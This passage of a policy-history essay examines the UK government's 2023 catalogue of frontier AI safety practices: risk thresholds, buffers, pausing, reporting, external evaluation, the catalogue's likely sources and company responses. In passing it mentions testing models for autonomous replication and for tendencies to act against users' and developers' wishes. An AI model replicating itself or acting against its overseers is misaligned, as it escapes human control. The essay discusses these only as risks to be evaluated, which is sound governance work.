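Once a company can assess risk, it has to decide which results would be unacceptable. These are the catalogue's "risk thresholds". DSIT gave the example of a company wanting to avoid deploying a model that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud".

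A company cannot yet test a model against that aim. DSIT therefore asked companies to express each threshold as specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. Two experts could look at identical results and disagree about whether the increase in risk was "significant". If the company had instead named a set of tasks, a success rate and the tools the model could use, the experts could check the threshold by counting the model's successes.

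DSIT argued that a company that knows exactly what counts as crossing a threshold can plan its response beforehand and act at once, and that outsiders can check whether it did. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected that experts could easily disagree about what this meant. Anthropic's wording is very close to DSIT's own example.

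*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* adopted the test in 2025 with a small change, requiring agreement among evaluators with access to the same *resources*. This version could be more demanding if it means that each evaluator must run the tests and reach the same answer. Either version makes a threshold clear but doesn't ensure that it is set at the right level, because observers could agree perfectly about whether a model had crossed a threshold that was far too high.

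DSIT also admitted that clear tests would not be enough. The science of evaluation was so new that a company probably could not list observations that would reliably detect every identified risk. So companies could also consider expert forecasts, information from other developers, worrying results from open-ended exploration, and what might happen when somebody combined the model with other models or tools.

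This is sensible, but it weakens the agreement that DSIT had just asked for, because experts are most likely to disagree about this looser kind of evidence. A company could use it to hold back a model that had passed every planned test, or to explain away a result that had crossed a threshold. DSIT's examples suggest that it had the first use in mind, but it did not rule out the second. It could have done so with a rule that extra evidence can only make a decision stricter.

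DSIT expected companies to refine their thresholds over time, to narrow the gap between a threshold's purpose and what the tests measured. But a company under commercial pressure could also raise a threshold. As a partial check, DSIT suggested that companies consult governments and other affected groups when setting thresholds, and that they might publish them.

DSIT warned about overshooting, where a model passes a threshold before anyone notices. It advised companies to set thresholds cautiously and to use lower buffer thresholds that would prompt action early.

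### From a crossed threshold to a pause

For each threshold, the company would commit in advance to take certain steps in development or deployment only if specific safeguards were in place. It would then assess the remaining risk, because the planned safeguards might not be enough.

DSIT suggested that companies could decide when the remaining risk was acceptable by using a standard from other industries, such as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues trace this standard to the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It typically requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Many industries also set an upper limit on acceptable risk and apply the cost test only below it. DSIT gave no figure for this limit. Without one, a company could argue that a very large risk was acceptable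 because reducing it further would cost too much.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues similarly argue that, for safeguards in general, a company should have to keep working until the risk is below a level it named beforehand, and that completing a list of procedures should not be enough.

The right safeguards also depend on what the company is about to do with the model. DSIT listed five stages: further training, small-scale use (such as by the company's own staff), large-scale release, the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible release. Large-scale release might be through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. In an irreversible release, the company publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. DSIT advised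 companies to deploy a model in small or reversible ways first, so that they could notice harm in time to limit it.

Some models might be dangerous merely to possess, since anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model. A company would need strong security for such a model before its own staff began using it, so a policy that applied only at public release would come too late.

The next practice is for companies to prepare to pause training, or to reduce access to models already in use, if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards in place. DSIT recommended that they warn customers this could happen and plan how to limit the disruption.

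Being ready to pause is a weaker commitment than promising to pause. Combined with the earlier commitment to proceed only with safeguards in place, it is nearly equivalent to that promise, but a company choosing from the catalogue could adopt one commitment without the other. The UK government said more directly in the press release that companies would state in advance the level of dangerous capability at which they would slow down or pause.

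The preparations matter because pausing could be expensive. Anderson-Samways and colleagues argue that a company without a plan will be less willing to stop, and suggest looking at practical arrangements such as companies' service agreements with customers. They also warn that if a careful developer pauses, its customers may switch to a less careful one. One company cannot solve this by planning alone, so they want developers to consider how to coordinate. DSIT encouraged companies to share information about managing risk but did not suggest a joint pause. The problem was real. Anthropic had once committed to pausing but later argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

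The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that considers advanced AI an existential danger, raised a more basic objection in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). It said that no one could scale frontier AI responsibly at that time. If so, the default should be to stop scaling rather than to continue until a threshold is reached. MIRI still thought most of the government's requests were fine.

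### Reporting and accountability

The UK government wanted AI companies to keep governments and each other informed about how they assessed and reduced risk. A company might describe which tests it ran on which models, how it monitored its safeguards, and who was involved. When a model met a threshold, the company would tell the relevant government authorities and propose safeguards. It would report again before deployment, after putting the safeguards in place and assessing the remaining risk.

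A separate chapter on reporting adds that, before a training run, a company would give the authorities a description of the planned model, its data and the maximum compute. It would also give them evidence from smaller models and an argument that the run was safe enough to carry out. It would update them at each evaluation checkpoint during training, give them a fuller account at deployment, and report safety incidents and near misses.

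The government was now recommending that developers justify a training run to a government before starting it, although only as a voluntary practice. This went well beyond the duty to report large models that it had suggested in its March white paper.

The catalogue did not specify which government body should receive the justification. DSIT defined a "relevant government authority" as a national or intergovernmental body with a suitable mandate, but acknowledged that governments were still considering which institutions those should be, and that this limited what companies could share.

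The last of the seven practices concerns accountability inside the company. The board might approve the scaling policy, named individuals would be responsible for key decisions, and separate roles within risk management would provide checks. Outsiders should also be able to verify that the company followed its policy. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted external auditors to confirm individual test results as well as the company's methods, since a company could use a sound method and still misread or misreport what it found.

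MIRI considered the absence of independent risk assessments a glaring gap in the government's requests. That is only partly fair, because DSIT did recommend independent testers and audits. But even if an outside tester reported that a model could write working attack code, the company would still estimate how likely the model was to cause harm and decide whether that risk was acceptable.

### What to test, when, and with what access

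The evaluation chapter covers evaluations such as benchmarks, which give measurements that others can repeat, and red teaming, which relies more on the ingenuity of a tester looking for ways to compromise or misuse the model.

DSIT wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, deception and manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. It also wanted them to test for societal harms such as bias, for weaknesses in the system's security, and for problems with controlling the system.

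DSIT defined controllability problems as a model's tendencies to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. But its example, autonomous replication, is a capability rather than a tendency, and ARC had already tested GPT-4 for it. A model might be able to replicate without tending to do so unasked, so a developer who tested only for the ability would not learn whether the model had the tendency.

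Testing should run through the model's whole life, with a different decision depending on it each time.

| Stage | What the developer tests | What the results inform |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier or similar models, to see how dangerous abilities grow with size | The risk assessment for the new model |
| During training and fine-tuning | The model itself, at checkpoints fixed in advance | Whether to pause or adjust training |
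| After training, before release | The finished model, more intensively if the release is riskier | Whether and how to release it |
| After release | The model in use, at regular intervals and after major updates | Whether to strengthen safeguards, limit access or withdraw it |

Tests on earlier models help the developer predict how a new model will perform. If the new model does much better at a dangerous task than predicted, the developer learns that its forecasts are unreliable and that the model is more capable.

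DSIT thought external evaluators were particularly important before a model's release, because release may be irreversible. External evaluators make the developer more accountable and bring expertise it may lack.

- *Time:* Evaluators should have enough time, and more as models become riskier or harder to evaluate.
- *Fine-tuning:* They should be able to train the model further, securely. Otherwise they cannot fully assess what people might do with it if the weights spread.
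- *Versions without safeguards:* These show what users could do if they got around the model's refusals, or what a thief could do after removing them.
- *Model families:* These are sets of models that differ in only one or two respects, such as size or training compute. With several points to compare, evaluators can better forecast how the next model will perform.
- *The complete system:* A product usually combines the main model with filters, an interface and plug-ins. A red team that cannot test all the parts may miss flaws in the defences.

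ARC tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning it and without access to the version that was released. Under DSIT's recommendations, ARC would have had much better grounds for a firm conclusion.

Letting evaluators download a model to their own computers creates more places from which someone can steal it, so DSIT advised companies to limit evaluators to secure interfaces unless the copies could be protected. For tests that touched on national security, it suggested a secure environment and officials with clearance. That suggestion fits Clifford's argument to MPs for a government tester.

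DSIT also said evaluators should be free to discuss their results, unless this would spread dangerous or proprietary information or harm competition. It did not say who would settle disputes over these exceptions. It also set no minimum testing period, so a company could decide how much time was enough.

Even with ideal access, evaluators would have had limited tools. DSIT conceded that many important properties of models had no accepted evaluation methods, and that nobody knew how reliable or predictive the existing methods were.

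### An invented example of overshooting

Thresholds and testing depend on each other. For example, a hypothetical company measures cyber ability with a fixed set of tasks and decides that a model that completes 50% of them is dangerous. It also sets a buffer threshold at 30%. If a model reaches it, the company will stop training until it has put stronger security in place.

The company is training a model that scores 28%. The table shows what happens as the company uses more compute, depending on how often it runs the tests.

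| Training compute | Score | With a test at each fourfold increase | With a test at each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 28% | Below both thresholds | Below both thresholds |
| Twice as much | 41% | No test | Above the buffer, so training stops |
| Four times as much | 55% | Above both thresholds | Training resumes only with safeguards in place |

If the company tests only at each fourfold increase, the score goes from 28% to 55% between tests. The model passes both thresholds without the company noticing, and its weights are on servers that the company has not yet secured. The company can stop training, but anyone who steals the weights will have a model that exceeds the danger level. If the company tests at each doubling, it sees the 41% result and stops in time.

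The buffer fails in the first case because it is too close to the danger level for such infrequent tests. Suppose the danger level is *D*, the buffer is *B*, and the largest rise in score between two tests is *g*. A model could score just under *B* on one test and almost *B* + *g* on the next. To be sure of stopping it below the danger level, the company needs

*D* − *B* ≥ *g*

Here *D* − *B* is 20 points. The fourfold increase adds 27 points, which is more than that gap, while the doublings add only 13 and 14. The company could therefore test after each doubling, or it could keep the less frequent tests and lower the buffer to 23%, in which case it would have to stop at the starting score of 28%.

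Measurement error makes the problem harder. If the set contained 100 tasks, chance alone could easily move a score near 30% by four or five points. If a skilled attacker could also get 10 points more out of the model than the company's testers did, the model that scored 41% would really be at 51%, already over the danger level. The gap would have to cover this error as well as the growth between tests, so it would need to be 24 points even with a test at each doubling.

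The scores are invented, but the testing interval is realistic. According to Anderson-Samways and colleagues, Anthropic's policy called for evaluations after each fourfold jump in compute and every three months. They report that Anthropic later also used a 50% boundary when it tested Claude 3 for autonomous replication. A model would cross the boundary if it passed at least half of the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in at least one attempt in ten. Whether an interval is short enough depends on how low the company sets its buffer and how fast the model improves.

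A company can only estimate in advance, from earlier models, how fast the model will improve. Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances thought it very likely that future systems would keep surprising people, according to the UK government's summary. DSIT recommended buffers in its chapter on scaling and checkpoints in its chapter on evaluation, but did not tell companies to choose one with the other in mind. It could have done so without knowing where any threshold should lie.

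### What the government left open

DSIT gave no values for the thresholds. In 2024 Anderson-Samways and colleagues tried to show what values might look like, using other industries' limits on the probability of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. In the survey they relied on, these limits ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. The Health and Safety Executive, a British regulator, set the one-in-10,000 limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter.

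They compared these limits with a provisional threshold in Anthropic's policy, which would be reached when AI became the "primary source of risk" in an area such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else, and cited an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a biological attack or similar disaster on that scale was above 1% a year. On those figures, Anthropic's threshold would permit at least a hundred times more risk than the most tolerant limit in the survey. The comparison is rough, but it shows what can happen when a company sets a limit without reference to the risks society accepts elsewhere. They called their suggestions very tentative, and wanted a government body, such as DSIT or its US counterpart on standards, or an industry body to eventually define standard thresholds.

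But a numerical threshold would not necessarily have met DSIT's own test. Risk estimates for AI are so unreliable that observers with the same information would disagree about whether a model exceeded a risk of one in 10,000 a year. They could agree more easily on whether it had completed half of a set of tasks, but not on how much harm that ability would cause.

DSIT did not clearly choose between these two kinds of threshold. It defined thresholds as levels of risk but linked them to dangerous capabilities, and its passage on accountability used the phrase "capabilities thresholds". The press release describes the point at which a company would pause only in terms of capability. Koessler and colleagues also took the catalogue as a sign that regulators were considering capability thresholds.

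The choice between a risk threshold and a capability threshold could determine whether a government hears about a dangerous model. DSIT defined thresholds in terms of the risk that remains "given currently existing mitigations". If a model can plan a serious cyberattack but its safeguards make it refuse, a company could reasonably conclude that the risk is below the threshold and that it has nothing to report. Under a capability threshold, the company would have to report the model whatever its safeguards, so the authorities would already know what the model could do if someone later found a way around the refusals.

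DSIT's wording leaves room for the procedure that Koessler and colleagues later recommended, which derives capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, but DSIT did not set out the steps. Companies mostly adopted capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every company policy METR studied in August 2024 used them.

It was also up to the companies to choose the thresholds. DSIT recognised that thresholds often concern risks that companies impose on other people, which is a reason for someone else to have the final say. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can consult the public and publish its thresholds, as DSIT suggested, and still choose thresholds that serve its own interests.

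There is a good case for much of this restraint. The Taskforce had not yet published an evaluation, and a value chosen in October 2023 would have been little better than a guess. It might have been too strict, which would have discredited the idea, or too lenient, in which case companies could have pointed to official approval. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, from February 2024, similarly argues against rushing to legislate, on the grounds that officials did not yet fully understand the risks or how best to reduce them.

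Some researchers outside government agreed. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) concludes that any legal duty to have a scaling policy should probably remain rather abstract for now. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute was still setting out which technical practices frontier developers most urgently needed and how it would work with industry to develop them.

The catalogue's voluntary basis was another reason for caution, since the government had no power to enforce a threshold and was still negotiating access to the companies' models. A company that disliked an official threshold could have ignored it, and perhaps the rest of the catalogue too. DSIT asked each company to explain its own approach, which at least produced public statements that others could compare.

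DSIT's catalogue was voluntary, but its advice on external evaluators was specific. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that all six companies met another of its practices, "Conduct research to advance AI safety", but suspected that it was too broad or vague to be useful and asked for tighter wording in future editions. Less than a week after the catalogue appeared, Donelan chaired the summit roundtable on capability scaling. The UK government's summary records the view that companies needed to put better policies in place within months, not years, and that these policies were "just the baseline" and no substitute for government standards and regulation.

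Immature science also does not explain why the catalogue named no recipient for reports, since the government could have chosen an office for companies to contact without knowing which capabilities were dangerous. Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute the day before, but it did not yet exist, and its relationship with companies was unsettled. DSIT could have named itself in the meantime. A company that followed the catalogue exactly and found that its model had crossed a threshold would have had to work out for itself whom to tell.

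## Which texts and organisations the catalogue drew on

Two outside researchers, Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone, had already proposed in June 2023 that leading AI labs share information with the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Whittlestone's profile page at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, lists the proposal among her work there. In August, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for UK policymakers that Whittlestone also helped to write, called for more "model reporting and information sharing" with regulators. DSIT used the same phrase as the title of its chapter on reporting, but left out the Office for AI.

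DSIT may well have taken the phrase from the briefing, although such a plain phrase can easily appear in two policy documents independently. Most claims about the catalogue's sources are based on comparisons like this one, because DSIT did not name the catalogue's authors.

The evidence for these links varies in strength. A link is documented if the government acknowledged it. It is probable if the dates and content fit and the people behind the earlier text were in contact with the department. It is merely possible if the only evidence is that the two texts contain a similar idea.

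### What the government disclosed

The UK government described the catalogue as a mixture of practices that some companies already followed and ideas that academics and civil society groups were considering. It thanked ten contributors:

- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society
- the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI
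- ARC, of which ARC Evals was then a part
- the British Computer Society (BCS), a professional body
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University
- GovAI
- CLTR, Whittlestone's think tank
- four academics at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI
- the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models
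- RAND

Of the organisations on the list, only ARC and RAND were also Taskforce partners. The list includes more groups concerned with the present effects of AI than the Taskforce had among its partners, and the catalogue's passages on bias and affected communities fit those groups' interests.

DSIT thanked all ten groups together for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices, so the acknowledgement does not show how much each contributed. It is good evidence that ARC, GovAI and CLTR were in contact with the drafters, but it does not connect any of them with the thresholds.

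DSIT separately said it had shared the document before publication with the companies that were about to publish their safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It did not say whether they had asked for changes or whether it had made any.

In the press release, the UK government called responsible capability scaling a new framework and "something several are already putting into action", but it did not name the companies. Anthropic was the only one of the six that had published a full policy of this kind before that day, so "several" probably included companies still working on theirs. The government still presented the framework as existing company practice rather than its own invention.

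The catalogue's seven footnotes add little. Most point to official guidance or to research on documenting datasets, and the chapter on capability scaling has none. Neither the catalogue nor the press release names the officials who drafted the text or any outsider on secondment who helped them.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The catalogue's best-documented source is the set of eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies that the White House announced on 21 July 2023. All six companies that published policies for the UK in October had made these commitments, Google DeepMind through its parent company. In the catalogue, the UK government acknowledged that the commitments overlapped with six of the nine processes it listed.

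| Process in the catalogue | Matching commitment of July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | None |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing by insiders and outsiders before release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Sharing information about risks with companies and governments; public reports on what models can do |
| Security controls | Protecting model weights from hackers and insiders |
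| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Helping outsiders to find and report flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks or similar marks |
| Research on AI risks | Research on risks to society |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | None |
| Data input controls and audits | None |

DSIT merged two of the commitments into one process. It left out the eighth, a commitment to use AI on society's greatest challenges, which is not a safety practice.

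The July commitments, a list of safety practices that the US government and most of the leading companies agreed on, did not require a company to decide in advance which test results would make it stop. By late October, the UK had put such thresholds in the first chapter of its own list.

The absence of thresholds from the July list is weak evidence that they were devised between July and October. The list also omits monitoring for misuse, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already monitoring their deployed systems by May. The companies had to agree to everything on the list, so they might have refused a practice that is missing from it. The comparison shows when thresholds entered government guidance, but the idea could be older.

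In a profile published before the UK summit, Whittlestone told TIME that the White House commitments were a good starting point, but she hoped the summit would bring meaningful oversight, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies". DSIT's catalogue asked companies for more than the commitments had, but it still relied on their promises.

### The testing plan and the survey of experts

Much of the chapter on evaluation resembles the paper that Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023. They had proposed the same sequence of tests that DSIT later recommended, for much the same reasons. The sequence starts with tests on earlier and smaller models before a new model is trained, and continues with checks after its release.

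Three of the groups that DSIT thanked were represented among the paper's 21 authors: ARC by Paul Christiano, CLTR by Whittlestone, and GovAI by Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung. Given these connections, the dates and the content, the catalogue probably drew on the paper, although DSIT did not cite it.

Shevlane and colleagues also wrote that a developer should delay a planned training run, or pause one under way, if results were sufficiently concerning. They did not say how to decide in advance which results would be sufficiently concerning.

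The paper proposes "dangerous capability thresholds" as a way to limit what rivals learn from each other's test results. If competing companies share detailed results, a company that learns it is behind may cut corners on safety to catch up. The paper therefore suggests that a developer could tell others only that a model has passed a certain threshold, which it could set high to avoid giving away details. The paper does not make crossing the threshold a reason to stop training.

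Shevlane and colleagues suggested in their paper that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing before release, including the time that outside testers have with the model. DSIT weakened this suggestion, asking only for "sufficient time".

In the same month, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) measured how much experts supported such practices. All seven authors worked at GovAI. Between 26 April and 8 May they invited 92 people from AI labs, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements about what labs aiming at artificial general intelligence should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They received 51 responses.

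On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements. Support averaged 1.9 for assessing risks before deployment and for testing for dangerous capabilities, and 1.8 for outside audits of models. Pausing development if a lab detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities scored 1.6, as did assessing risks before training. Support was lower for involving governments, averaging 1.1 for registering large training runs with a state body and 0.9 for notifying one before deployment.

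Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording partly explained the high level of agreement. They chose people they considered leading experts, and thought the sample was probably biased towards those they knew. Around half of the respondents worked at AI labs. The survey is therefore better evidence of what a small professional community found acceptable in spring 2023 than of what risk experts in general would have advised.

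The 50 statements did not include a call for labs to fix in advance the results that would trigger a pause. The authors noted that exactly what a lab should do when it detected a dangerous capability was still an open question. At their workshop on 5 May, participants listed how to define thresholds and adjust them over time among the questions that still needed research.

DSIT recommended versions of many of the practices in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, who had suggested that the UK use their findings in drafting its AI regulations. The survey is a possible source, but its statements came from company practice, existing proposals and conversations with experts, all of which DSIT could have consulted directly. The survey may have mattered more as reassurance that experts, including many at the companies, would accept DSIT's recommendations.

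### From assessed risk to a set response

DSIT cited only one paper on frontier AI regulation, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023). The paper proposed an initial set of safety standards: assessing a model's risks, letting outside experts examine it, basing deployment decisions on the assessed risk, and responding to new information after release. DSIT cited it in a footnote for a different point, that some training data may make a model more dangerous. The footnote shows that somebody involved in the catalogue knew the paper, but not that the thresholds came from it.

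The paper's deployment standard is the closest of the earlier proposals to DSIT's idea of a risk threshold. Developers would follow a protocol that sets a response for each level of assessed risk, and the paper gives an example of each level.

| Assessed severe risk | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers school biology questions |
| None found, but notable uncertainty | Limits on who can receive the weights, and close monitoring for perhaps a year | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
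| Some, with safe uses remaining | Strong safeguards, such as identity checks and bans on some applications | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them |
| Severe, and impossible to reduce with enough confidence | No deployment; protection against theft, and possibly deletion | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

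This has the same basic form as the catalogue's thresholds, since the assessment leads to a response decided in advance. But the protocol deals with finished models, while DSIT also applied the idea to training and internal use. Anderljung and colleagues did suggest making the start of training conditional on safety and security milestones, as one of several practices that still needed development.

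Several phrases in the catalogue also resemble earlier texts.

| Subject | Earlier text | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Anderljung and colleagues: "Conduct thorough risk assessments informed by evaluations" | "Conduct thorough risk assessments before developing and deploying new models" |
| Causes of harm | Anderljung and colleagues: "intentional misuse or accident" | "intentional misuse or accident" |
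| Harmful tendencies | Shevlane and colleagues: "propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities" | "propensities to apply their capabilities" in unwanted ways |
| Reporting | Janjeva and colleagues: "model reporting and information sharing" | The same words, as a chapter title |

DSIT put the tendencies in the third row under the heading of "controllability", a term Anderljung and colleagues had used for how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. But DSIT's definition, which refers to propensities and capabilities, is closer to how Shevlane and colleagues described alignment. The drafters seem to have combined one paper's term with the other's definition.

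Shared wording is limited evidence of influence. The July paper exists in more than one version, so a phrase in a later version may not have been in the one DSIT's drafters read. Researchers in this field also talk to one another and pick up the same expressions. But the footnote, the contact with GovAI and CLTR, and the similar treatment of assessed risk together make it probable that the paper influenced the catalogue's approach to risk.

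DSIT used its sources selectively, including the paper it cited. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They acknowledged the drawback that somebody must judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by how advanced a model was, which avoids this problem, and DSIT's definition takes a similar approach.

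The August briefing was a joint project of CLTR and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, so two of the thanked organisations helped produce it. Janjeva and colleagues recommended audits based on tests for high-risk capabilities before deployment, and clearer guidance on which test results would verify that a model met a "safety threshold". They did not tie this pass mark to a series of safeguards or say when a developer should pause training. The briefing probably informed the reporting chapter and may have informed the evaluation chapter, but it is unlikely to be the source of capability scaling.

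### The responsible scaling texts of September 2023

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published an explanation of such policies a week later. Both came out about a month before the catalogue.

Anthropic divided models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous biological agents. A model's abilities would determine its level, and each level required certain security and deployment measures. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

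ARC Evals described a general form of policy that any company could use. It said the policy should state which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue with the current protections, what those protections are, how the company will test for the abilities, and what it will do if a model reaches the limit too soon. The policy should also let outsiders check that the company is keeping its promises.

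All of these elements appear in the catalogue's seven practices on capability scaling. DSIT's name for the framework differs from the September name mainly in adding the word "capability", and one passage uses the phrase "responsible capability scaling policy".

The papers from May and July contained many of the ideas behind this approach. Shevlane and colleagues described dangerous capability tests and pauses, and Anderljung and colleagues described matching responses to levels of risk. The September texts combined these ideas into if-then commitments, which a company makes before it knows the test results. DSIT published the same combination a month later under nearly the same name. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly since ARC was among the contributors and Anthropic saw the document before publication.

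The government said that companies were already using the framework, which confirms a general link to company practice. It did not say which company's policy the drafters used or whether they worked from ARC Evals' text, so the link to either September document is probable but not confirmed. The evidence that the thresholds came from these documents is stronger than the evidence for any earlier text.

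DSIT officials could have heard about responsible scaling in conversation weeks or months before either text appeared, so the publication dates do not show when the department learned of the idea. Barnes had said in the spring that her team was drafting standards, and Schuett and colleagues noted in May that ARC was developing a standard on dangerous capability evaluations for leading AI companies. ARC Evals was a Taskforce partner by 7 September. Officials may also have been working on their own version at the same time.

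### The people who connected the texts

Whittlestone had the most connections. She co-wrote the evaluation paper, the regulation paper and the August briefing, and took part in the GovAI survey. She worked at CLTR and was a GovAI affiliate, which linked her to two of the ten contributors. According to TIME, she spent much of her time advising UK officials on the technical details behind AI policy. She was about to start her part-time post at DSIT.

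Whittlestone therefore probably influenced what DSIT's policy teams knew and considered. She may also have written some of the catalogue, but this is less certain. She told TIME she almost worried that attention around UK policy had gone too far towards extreme risks, with too little given to inequality, disinformation and concentrated power. If she advised on the catalogue, she may have argued for its passages on societal harm as much as for thresholds.

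Jade Leung co-wrote both the evaluation paper and the regulation paper while at OpenAI, before she joined the Taskforce. She and Christiano may each have contributed directly to the catalogue, but neither contribution is established. Christiano's co-authorship of the evaluation paper shows that he supported such tests in May, but does not connect him with DSIT's text.

These papers came from a small group of people, seven of whom worked on both the evaluation paper and the regulation paper. When the two papers and the August briefing agree, it is partly because they share authors.

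The overlap continued after the catalogue was published. Schuett and Anderljung joined Koessler in writing a 2024 study of risk thresholds that discusses it, and they thank Bill Anderson-Samways, whose own study examines the catalogue's scaling chapter. Their comments may still be right, but they do not come from unconnected experts.

Outside advisers are also hard to separate from the companies. The evaluation paper had 21 authors, including ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. These thirteen company employees had helped to write the testing plan before DSIT drew up its recommendations to their employers. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also contributed to the regulation paper. ARC Evals in turn influenced the companies through its work on their scaling policies.

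This could be an advantage, since people inside the companies know what tests are feasible. Anderljung and colleagues, many of whom worked at companies themselves, warned that rules based on private-sector expertise may be biased towards industry. They recommended detailed input from academia and civil society before governments acted. DSIT's list of contributors suggests that it sought such input, but does not show how much weight DSIT gave it.

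### What DSIT added and left out

DSIT's most noticeable change to the September framework was to define thresholds as levels of risk, whereas Anthropic and ARC Evals had defined them mainly by dangerous abilities. A plausible reason for the change appears in the regulation paper, where Anderljung and colleagues argued that an ability should count as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. They also thought an assessment should consider society's defences.

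DSIT's definition, which takes existing safeguards into account, follows this reasoning. But DSIT did not apply the change consistently, so it may have been less deliberate than it looks. An official or contributor may have used ordinary risk-management terms without intending to depart from the September texts.

The ALARP standard probably came from that vocabulary too, and British officials would not have needed an AI researcher to suggest it.

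DSIT was also more specific about notifying governments, since it tied the notices to thresholds. Lab employees in the GovAI survey had only mildly supported a weaker version, which was notifying a state body before deployment. Their support averaged 0.5, compared with 1.0 in civil society and 1.5 among academics, although Schuett and colleagues found that the differences were not statistically significant. The government had its own reasons for wanting the information, so notification is the practice officials are most likely to have strengthened beyond what companies were offering. The papers of May, July and August had all already proposed reporting to regulators.

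DSIT left out the compulsory measures that some of its sources had raised. Shevlane and colleagues had advised policymakers to consider mandatory external audits for highly capable models. Janjeva and colleagues wanted the government to explore licensing and legal liability, and to prohibit some uses of autonomous AI agents, such as control of the power supply or the nuclear deterrent. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation by companies would probably not provide enough protection. They discussed giving a regulator the power to punish violations, or requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

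The same literature gave DSIT reasons to wait before regulating. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and that a regulator without enough technical staff might depend on the companies it oversaw. They recommended early investment in standards and testing methods, much as the UK was doing with the catalogue and the Taskforce, but they saw this investment as preparation for enforcement.

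## The safety policies companies published at the government's request

No law backed the government's catalogue, so it relied on AI companies to describe their own safety practices in public. Donelan wrote to several of them in September 2023. On 27 October the government published links to answers from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

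The Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, listed the same seven companies as having frontier models or working towards them. Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, was a late addition, according to MIRI. The UK government counted only the other six in its press release.

### What the government asked for

The published answers cover the nine subjects that became the catalogue's chapters. Google DeepMind (2023) described the September request as covering "7 areas", so officials may have added or divided subjects later. Anthropic had already answered on all nine in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023).

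Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) published the government's questions above the company's answers. On capability scaling, the government asked for any draft or final policy on how the company made decisions about developing and releasing increasingly capable models. The policy was to include the conditions under which the company would consider it "unsafe to continue" or would disclose the risk to others, such as governments.

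ARC Evals explained responsible scaling policies in much the same terms in late September. Donelan sent her letter that month, at most 11 days after Anthropic published its policy and possibly before it. If the letter contained this question, officials were working with the idea about a month before they published the catalogue. That would make it more likely that they had learned of it in conversation with ARC Evals or the companies, as well as from the published texts.

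The government could not compel companies to reply. In the catalogue, it said it had "encouraged" them to publish their policies, and ministers used the same verb when they reported to Parliament after the summit. The government used publicity to put pressure on companies. The summit website, archived as the UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023), linked to each company's answers under the same nine headings, so readers could compare all seven companies on one subject. A company that had refused would have been easy to spot days before the summit.

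### What the companies said about capability scaling

Anthropic could send its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September, which already tied tests and safeguards to thresholds and promised a pause.

OpenAI (2023) published its response on 26 October, describing a policy it was still writing. It planned to track risks in cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, and promised "a spectrum of actions" to protect against catastrophe. It did not say which result would trigger which action, or whether any result would make it stop training.

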